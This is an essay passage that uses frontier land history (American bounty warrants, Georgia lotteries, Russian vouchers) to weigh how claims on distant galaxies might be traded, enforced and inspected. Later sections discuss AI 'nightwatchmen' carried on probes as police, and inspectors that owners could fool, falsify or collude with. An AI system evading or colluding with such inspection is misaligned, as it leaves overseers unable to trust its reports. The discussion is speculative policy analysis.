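The government moved away from land races. On April 22, 1889, about 50,000 people lined up at the edge of a district in Oklahoma and rushed in at noon to claim some 12,000 plots. Others had already sneaked in. In 1901 the government used a lottery for another part of Oklahoma, one of two land lotteries that Bleakley and Ferrie (2010) planned to study in *Shocking Behavior*.

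Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that the government got something in return for the waste. Settlers who rushed in helped hold disputed land against Native Americans and other rivals, which cost the government less than sending soldiers. On this view, the United States rewarded speed because other people also claimed the land. A power that feared a rival in space would have the same reason to reward the fastest settlers, whatever they planned to do with the galaxies.

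### Who wrote the rules

In *The Myth of the Frontier*, García-Jimeno and Robinson (2011) ask why American colonies founded at about the same time turned out so differently. They found that countries with larger frontiers are poorer today where political institutions were worst at the time of expansion, but richer where institutions were better. Larger frontiers went with more democracy everywhere, though the link was stronger where institutions had been good to begin with. They think Turner saw the frontier as beneficial because he already lived in a country with good institutions.

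These are correlations among a small number of countries that also differ in many other ways. The explanation is still plausible, because whoever controls a government can decide who gets new land. In 1878 Argentina paid for a military campaign in the south by selling bonds that investors could exchange for land the army had not yet conquered. Much of that land went to a few hundred owners, whereas homesteaders in the United States received plots of 160 acres.

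This weakens the prediction that open resources go to whoever wants them most. Many poor Argentines would have liked a farm, but they had no money for the bonds and little influence over the government. If a few rulers or companies controlled access to space, they could reward their allies in the same way, and what everyone else wanted would make little difference.

### Soldiers who sold their land

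Between 1847 and 1855, Congress passed four laws giving veterans and their heirs warrants, certificates that each entitled the holder to a plot of public land, usually 40 to 160 acres. *Military Bounty Land Policies*, a chapter of the official *History of Public Land Law Development*, counts 552,494 warrants for 61.2 million acres. Oberly's *Military Bounty Land Warrants in the United States, 1847-1900* (1991) estimates that about one American family in nine received a warrant.

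Oberly traced a sample of about 2,700 warrants for a book on the subject. Henderson (2010), in *Sixty Million Acres!*, a genealogist's account of that book, reports that fewer than 5% of recipients used their warrants to take land for themselves. Nearly all of them sold their warrants instead. Many were old men in eastern states who did not want to start a farm in Iowa. They are the closest historical match for a contented person with a claim on a distant galaxy.

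The government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre, so a 160-acre warrant could replace $200 in cash. The market price of a warrant depended heavily on whether the law let its owner sell it.

| Date | Type of warrant | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|
| When the market opened | 1847 warrants | 65 to 78 cents |
| April 1851 | 1850 warrants, sale forbidden | 38 to 50 cents |
| Early 1852 | 1850 warrants, sale still forbidden | About 50 cents |
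| Early 1852 | 1847 warrants, sale allowed | 68 to 81 cents |
| Late March 1852, after Congress allowed sales | 1850 warrants | 62 cents |
| 1854 | Warrants in general | Nearly $1.20 |
| May 1859 | 160-acre warrants | 82 cents to the seller, 85 cents from the buyer |

Brokers bought veterans' 1850 land warrants despite the ban on sales. They treated each deal as a promise to hand over the land later, and they paid less because a court might not uphold it.

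Some of the earliest sellers did much worse than the table suggests. *Military Bounty Land Policies* recounts that an Ohio congressman told the House in 1850 about two former members who had helped pass the 1847 law and then, through agents in New Orleans and elsewhere, bought soldiers' claims for $10, $20 or $30 each. One of the two made about $100,000. Over the whole period, however, veterans received 80% of face value and followed the market shrewdly, according to *Sixty Million Acres*, Winkle's review of Oberly's book.

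Claims changed hands quickly. By the end of 1850, people had used warrants to take 8.1 million acres, about 60% of what the 1847 law had granted, according to the yearly totals in *Military Bounty Land Policies*. A few owners had still not used their warrants in 1906, half a century after the last of the four laws. *History of Public Land Law Development* records 18,832 unused warrants that year, which could still have been used to claim more than two million acres.

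Many of the buyers were professionals. Swierenga (1966), in *Land Speculator “Profits” Reconsidered*, identified 984 people who each acquired at least 1,000 acres of government land in 33 counties of central Iowa, where buyers often paid with warrants. Two-thirds of them lived in Iowa. Of the 263 Iowans whose occupations Swierenga could trace, 40% were mainly bankers or land dealers.

The largest investor from outside the state, James Easley of Virginia, acquired 328,508 acres. More than 85% of that was for settlers who could not pay at once and bought from him on credit. The standard interest rate on such sales was 40%. Easley kept 47,546 acres as an investment and rented out none of it in 27 years. In 1875 he refused a farmer who offered to fence an empty plot in exchange for grazing animals on it.

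Most of the land moved from people with no use for it to people who wanted to farm, but middlemen took a large cut and some of the land lay idle for decades. Winkle reports that Oberly judged the system to be fair and efficient, and to have raised land speculation by no more than 12%. Settlers also gained, because they could buy a warrant for less than the government charged for the same land.

Veterans got a good price because many people wanted farms and everyone knew the government's price per acre. Neither is true of galaxies. In the thousand-person market, which had only ten eager buyers, each contented seller gained less than 1%.

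### Georgia's lotteries

Georgia gave away almost three-quarters of its land through eight lotteries in the early nineteenth century. Politicians wanted a method that was hard to corrupt because land companies had bribed a majority of the legislature in the 1790s. Officials put the names of eligible people in one barrel and slips for the plots in another, with enough blanks to match the number of names. Nearly every white man in the state could enter. Winners did not have to live on the land and could sell their claims at once.

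Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty*, followed more than 14,000 men who were eligible for the 1832 lottery of Cherokee land. Because the winners were drawn at random, differences between them and the losers should come from the prize. In 1850, winners were on average $700 richer, about the median wealth of the sample. But the lottery had mainly moved people from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top, and the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers.

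The comparison cannot show what happened to any particular man, because some who would have been poor may have become rich while others lost everything. Poor winners had claimed their prizes about as often as rich ones, so they must have lost or spent the money afterwards. Bleakley and Ferrie think people differed in how well they could hold on to wealth, whether through impatience, recklessness or poor farm management. If people received equal shares of the galaxies and could sell them immediately, some might likewise have nothing a generation later.

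*Peopling the Land by Lottery* (Weiman, 1991) examines land sales in western Georgia after a lottery in the 1820s. Large slaveholders, who had better access to the market, bought the best cotton land, often before they moved there. Families with small farms ended up on poorer soil. Poor families could not pay as much for the good soil, though they may have wanted it just as much.

The lotteries also set plot sizes that trade took generations to undo. Before each lottery, surveyors divided the land into a grid with one plot size per region, from 40 acres where people expected gold to 490 acres around the southeastern swamps. Few of these sizes suited the farms that people later wanted. In a market without friction, this would hardly have mattered, because owners would have traded land until every farm was the right size.

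Landowners on the Georgia frontier were extremely slow to change the size of their farms from the original lottery plots. In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) found that the average farm size in an area matched the original plot size almost exactly for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect disappeared only after 150 years. On one page of tax records from Lowndes County in 1830, at least 26 of the 28 farms were a single lottery plot, a simple multiple of one or a simple fraction of one. They estimate that the badly sized plots lowered land values by about 20% in 1880.

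Each plot was easy to sell whole, but changing the size of a farm was harder. A farmer who needed 100 more acres had to get them from the neighbours, who had their own farms to keep intact. The thousand-person market leaves out this problem because its distant units are interchangeable. A collector who wants a million galaxies of any kind could buy them from any willing seller. Someone who wanted an unbroken region, perhaps as a wilderness or for defence, would face the Georgia farmer's problem, and how officials first drew the boundaries might matter for a very long time.

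Just across the border in Alabama and Florida, the federal government sold land piece by piece, and buyers chose how much to take and when. Within 20 miles of Georgia's lottery land, they took about 50 years to buy 80% of the land they would eventually buy. This was slower than the lotteries, which gave every plot an owner on the first day, but it let people choose sizes that suited them, which is a point in favour of releasing galaxies in stages.

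### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 the Russian government began to offer each of its 148 million citizens, including children, a voucher that cost 25 rubles and had a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could exchange vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them for cash. Over the next two years, a voucher usually sold for between $5 and $20. Even at $20, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion, although they could buy a large part of Russian industry.

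Hundreds of funds collected tens of millions of vouchers, and many of the funds later collapsed. Managers and workers could buy most of the shares in their own companies on favourable terms. By 1994 they owned about two-thirds of the average privatized company, and managers later bought many of the workers' shares.

Russia's most valuable companies changed hands in another way. In 1995 the government borrowed money from a few banks and gave them stakes in oil and metal companies as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks auctioned the stakes, mostly to themselves or their partners. The owners of one bank got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, and within two years the company was worth several billion dollars. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated in 2005 that 22 owners or groups controlled around 40% of Russian industry, about a decade after every citizen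 had received an equal claim.

This record only partly supports the fear that free resale will concentrate ownership. Many citizens did sell their claims very quickly and for very little. But insider discounts and rigged auctions did more to determine who got the best companies, and both required the government's help.

The Russians also knew much less about what they were selling than the American veterans did. They had no official price to compare with an offer, inflation was extreme, and nobody knew whether a later government would respect the shares. A claim on a galaxy would be more like a Russian voucher than a land warrant in this respect, since Thomas Kwa's rough estimates of its price differ by a factor of a hundred.

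### How far the analogy goes

Few of the people in these cases already had all they wanted. Homesteaders and emigrants were often poor and went to make a living, and many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed food or cash. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a claim on space once they were comfortable. A rich and contented owner can turn down a bad offer. She might keep her galaxy out of sentiment or forget about it, like the owners of the warrants still unused in 1906.

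The buyers were different too. Speculators in Iowa could profit only because farmers were ready to buy or borrow from them. A speculator in galaxies would also need final buyers. If most people have no use for galaxies, those buyers must be collectors, altruists, expansionists or AI systems with open-ended goals. Frontier history cannot show how many of them there will be.

This history may also understate how concentrated ownership could become. A family could work only so much land, so even when speculators bought first, much of Iowa ended up as ordinary farms. A person or machine with linear wants would have no reason to stop acquiring more or to divide a holding among smaller buyers.

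Space has no known inhabitants, so claiming it would not repeat the worst feature of past frontiers, the dispossession of people already living there. That could change if people settled a galaxy before its legal owner took any interest in it. *Military Bounty Land Policies* describes how the 1847 law barred veterans from using warrants on land that a settler was already farming, and settlers in a distant galaxy might expect the same protection. They would also be much harder to evict than a squatter in Iowa, because the nearest court could be millions of light years away.

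Distance would also make bad boundaries harder to correct. Georgia's farmers could settle a sale by riding over to their neighbours, and they still needed 150 years to undo the surveyors' grid. Owners in galaxies a million light years apart would wait two million years for a reply to an offer, so they would have to agree on most trades before anyone left home.

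## Would it be fair to buy out people who want little, and would the deals last?

If owners have to agree on most trades before anyone sets out into space, most sellers will decide without having thought much about distant space. Galaxies would be cheapest at that point, and some of the altruists who might buy them wonder whether they should.

### The teacup and the reservoir

In one online debate, an altruist asked whether people like themselves should try to acquire nearly all the stars. At first, this felt to the altruist like a selfish grab for power. But if other people do not care about distant stars, a trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, and forbidding it seemed to the altruist more patronizing than offering it.

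The altruist imagined a planet with two species. The paperclip-maximizers want as many paperclips as possible, and the teacup-protectors want to preserve one holy teacup. The protectors keep a sphere around their home, perhaps 100 light years across, and the maximizers get the rest of the cosmos and promise never to put the teacup at risk. Under that promise, the maximizers must turn down a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the universe and a 40% chance of destroying it, even though it would raise the expected number of paperclips by a fifth. Dividing the universe equally would do nothing more for the protectors, because they want only the one teacup.

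A sphere of that size around the Sun contains over a thousand stars. If 8 billion people shared them equally, each person would have about five million times the power that all of humanity uses now.

A critic compared the plan to buying a village's rivers and reservoirs from people who do not know that a drought is coming in ten years. The villagers agree to every sale, and when the drought comes they are at the buyers' mercy. The critic thought decent buyers would warn the village and share the water. Likewise, the critic thought, they would wait to divide the stars until everyone understood what was at stake, and then divide them fairly.

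The altruist replied that the villagers are wrong about a fact and would refuse to sell if they knew the truth. Someone who does not care how many happy lives exist in other galaxies may not be wrong about anything. The two sides therefore disagree about whether this indifference is a value or a mistake.

Being content with little is probably a value in some people and a mistake in others. Of the people who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, only some would change their answers if they saw both questions side by side. A seller can also be wrong about facts that matter to her values. For example, she may want a very long life and not know that a galaxy could help provide one. Buyers could answer much of the drought objection by telling sellers what galaxies might be good for and giving them time to think. The altruist did not want to go further and bargain with an imagined,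 wiser version of each seller, since that would overrule the actual person.

People who have no plans for the stars may still care what happens to them. Another participant would let a buyer have one star, but would sell more only if the buyer credibly promised to leave the rest alone.

Even when both sides are well informed and willing, the price may be unfair. In the thousand-person market, each buyer did as well as if they had received 46 times as much of everything, while each seller gained less than 1%. The teacup story shows that both sides can gain, but it gives no reason to think they should gain so unequally.

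### The inequality of one decade

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an online essay from July 2026, objects to the tradable claims in that plan. Its author would rate the plan's future as better than at least 95% of the outcomes they expect, but does not want people to accept this part of it. The author argues that whoever happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived would own most of the cosmos for good, and that if energy buys years of life, the poor would die much sooner than the rich.

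The author takes little comfort in the plan's poorest people being rich by 2026 standards. Hardly anyone in a rich country now dies of famine, but some people still die because they have no home or cannot get care for a treatable illness. The author also expects politicians to shorten "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich" to "a permanent underclass is fine". People who expect the division to be final also have a reason to take reckless risks beforehand and to fight any safety measure that delays their profits.

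*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such inequality would be permanent. Wages are far higher than in Karl Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people have political power. Property rights and free contracts brought growth, and democratic governments then built welfare states that nobody could have designed in advance. One reader of the July essay expected support for redistribution to grow again. People often defend inequality as a reward for hard work or as necessary for markets to function, and the reader thought neither defence would hold once superintelligent machines did the work.

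But the governments that built welfare states could tax factories within their borders, and workers could strike. People whose labour nobody needs would gain no leverage by striking, and no government on Earth could collect taxes from a galaxy too far away to send anything back. Later generations might well correct inequality near the Sun, but they would have much more trouble doing so farther away.

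### Shares that nobody can sell

The July essay's first remedy is to make each person's share inalienable, meaning the owner cannot transfer it even if she wants to. In the United States, people already cannot sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits, and some trusts stop heirs from pledging their inheritance to creditors. The essay contrasts these rules with Russia's vouchers, which people could sell.

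The second remedy, assigning most of space in later rounds, would need a way to keep the contest fair if earlier winners had used their resources to make themselves more capable.

Both remedies block trades that the two sides want. The essay answers that the law already forbids people to sell their own future, for example by selling themselves into slavery. It also argues that shares probably wouldn't lie idle, since an owner could at least mine hers and send the output to Earth. That would work only for the nearer galaxies. Even at the speed of light, a ship that must return can go only half as far as one that doesn't, which puts seven-eighths of the accessible galaxies out of its range.

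The best reason for a ban is that sellers' wants may change. Suppose a contented seller in the thousand-person market later comes to want what the ten buyers want, and nobody will sell her anything back. She has about 1.009 near units and a tenth of a distant one. With 90% of her concern now on distant resources, the change in her position since before the sale is

0.1 × ln 1.009 + 0.9 × ln 0.1 ≈ −2.07.

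That is as bad as losing 87% of everything she originally owned. On the same scale, selling gained her only 0.0067 while she was content. If she gives her future wants the same weight as her present ones, she should sell only if the chance of such a change is below about one in 300.

An informed seller could work this out and refuse, so the argument supports a legal ban only if many people would misjudge how much they might change. A right to buy the share back at the original price would also protect her while letting the trade go ahead. But buyers would hesitate to build anything in a galaxy they might have to return.

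### What the sellers' children might want

A seller can accept the risk that she will later change her mind, but her descendants have no say in the sale. If they come to care about the stars, they may feel trapped in an unfair deal.

Another participant in the debate over buying the stars suggested that the contract include a right to move. Settlers' children could return to the region around Earth if they followed its rules. The contract would also reserve some space for the children of people who stayed, in case they wanted to start colonies. The buyers would give up little, since even 1% of the accessible universe would be ample.

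The reserve should consist of nearby galaxies, because the expansion of space carries the farthest ones out of reach first. The right to return would be worthless to people born in the outer seven-eighths of the galaxies, who could never get back in time. Their parents or their probes' designers would have made that choice for them.

Negotiators may sign before they have thought about any of this. *Carving up the future* compares this to the treaty of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them. They finished it within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and knowledge from only one voyage, while Columbus still insisted that he had reached Asia. The people who lived in the Americas had no say. The treaty line is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese today, but it did not stop the English, French and Dutch from founding colonies on land assigned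 to Spain and Portugal.

The essay recommends that people first agree to rule out a few things, such as immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It also suggests drafting principles now, because hurried negotiators may borrow whatever text already exists.

### Why someone might break the bargain

A very low price makes a sale less secure, which is the reason for the $250 minimum in Thomas Kwa's price estimate. Buyers might therefore do better by paying more than they have to. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 to its buyer. At a price of 1, there is an even chance that a later government will cancel the sale without a refund, so the buyer can expect to gain

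0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49.

If a price of 10 seemed fair enough to cut that chance to 5%, the expected gain would be

0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85.

These numbers are invented. One generous buyer could not achieve this alone, because a government would probably uphold or cancel the whole auction. Buyers would have to agree on a minimum price or ask the seller to set one.

Buyers who fear their deals will be reversed also have a reason to launch their probes immediately, since probes get harder to catch as they move away. If they did, people would lose the long period they could otherwise spend reflecting before dividing the resources.

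The sellers may have more to fear than the buyers because, as one participant in the debate pointed out, people would make the deal when resources were plentiful and the balance of power would shift afterward. Settlers who had spread 1,000 light years in every direction would have about 8,000 times as many stars as a protected sphere 100 light years across, and 80 million times as many once they held the whole Milky Way. They would gain almost nothing by seizing the sphere's stars, but they might want the Earth, which has no substitute.

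The shift could begin before anyone leaves the solar system. Forethought warns that grabbing resources within it could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one. A contract signed between equals would then depend on the stronger side's goodwill. *Dos Capital* questions whether private property would last indefinitely on the scale of galaxies, since it is not obvious that it would do so even under normal conditions on Earth.

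### Cheating two million light years away

Some bargains would fail because nobody could check whether they were being kept. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers full of hedonium look much like computers running copies of Earl, so Andy can make more hedonium instead. Even if Earl finds out, the news takes two million years to reach him, and Earl will have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

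Suppose what Andy receives each year is worth twice what he gives up, and count what he gives up in a million years as one unit. If he is honest for T million years, his net gain is T units. If he cheats, he gains 4 units, because he receives 2 units per million years for the two million years before Earl stops. So he does better by being honest only if the deal would otherwise last more than four million years and he cares about later years as much as earlier ones. With a partner a billion light years away, the deal would have to last more than two billion years.

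Inspections could help. In another online discussion, one person argued that complete ownership of a galaxy is a bad bargain for everyone. An owner who can keep everybody else out could run torture simulations, so others would demand a very high price for that right. They should accept much less from an owner who allowed inspections that could prove no torture simulations were running and reveal nothing else.

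A second person doubted that this would be stable. An owner who controlled the inspectors could falsify the results, and an outsider who controlled them could use false accusations as an excuse for war. Inspectors from different sides could collude. The first person proposed a superintelligent inspector that both sides helped to design, smart enough to notice when someone was trying to fool it and committed to neutrality.

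### An enforcer that travels with the settlers

Forethought proposes putting a nightwatchman on every probe to serve as both inspector and police. It would have to be on site because other galaxies are too far away to govern from Earth. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's point that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months. A message to Andromeda would take roughly ten million times as long.

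The nightwatchmen would have to leave with the first capable probes, since settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower nightwatchmen sent later. They would also have to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all of space and the whole future, was well below one. If each of 2 × 10²¹ stars had its own nightwatchman, each one's chance of ever failing would have to be far less than one in 2 × 10²¹.

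Such a nightwatchman would solve the problem of shifting power for the contented people in their sphere, because each of their neighbours would live under it and be weaker than it, however many stars they owned. It could enforce the right to move and the deal between Earl and Andy, and perhaps collect taxes for shared goods.

The proposal could also prevent disasters that no local defence would stop. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger it on purpose. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Toby Ord's point that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing the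 disaster, the chance for the whole galaxy would be about one in ten per century.

This kind of danger changed the mind of Parrack, who had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny and of fixing the rules permanently. Parrack came to think that catastrophes mattered more and that defending each system was not enough. Parrack now thinks it may be possible to set loose definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that people could amend later.

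Amending the rules would be difficult in practice. Forethought suggests that people could vote on changes and send them to every nightwatchman, but the most distant settlements will eventually be too far away for any message to reach them. Those settlements would keep the last rules they received. If those rules upheld a sale and did not allow the buyers' descendants to return anything, the sale could not be undone, even if everyone had come to regard it as a swindle.

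The rules could also be wrong about what to forbid. The space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests advanced AI may have to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. One reader asked why delegates whose AI systems were that good at philosophy wouldn't have them work out the rest of morality before negotiating a treaty. One of the plan's writers agreed this was basically the right approach, but said making AI systems that good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default. If the systems weren't good enough, every probe could carry the same mistaken definition.

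Using different designs would limit the damage from some flaws but not others. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would carry a 1% chance that every colony was flawed. With ten designs, the chance that at least one was flawed would be nearly 10%, but each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies. Using ten designs is safer if the flaw lets someone mistreat people locally, but more dangerous if it lets someone trigger vacuum decay.

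Forethought also considers having the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star system and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others by then. On some plausible theories of cosmology, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nobody would be left to stop settlers from creating suffering, or to make them keep any promise their ancestors had made to the people who sold the stars.
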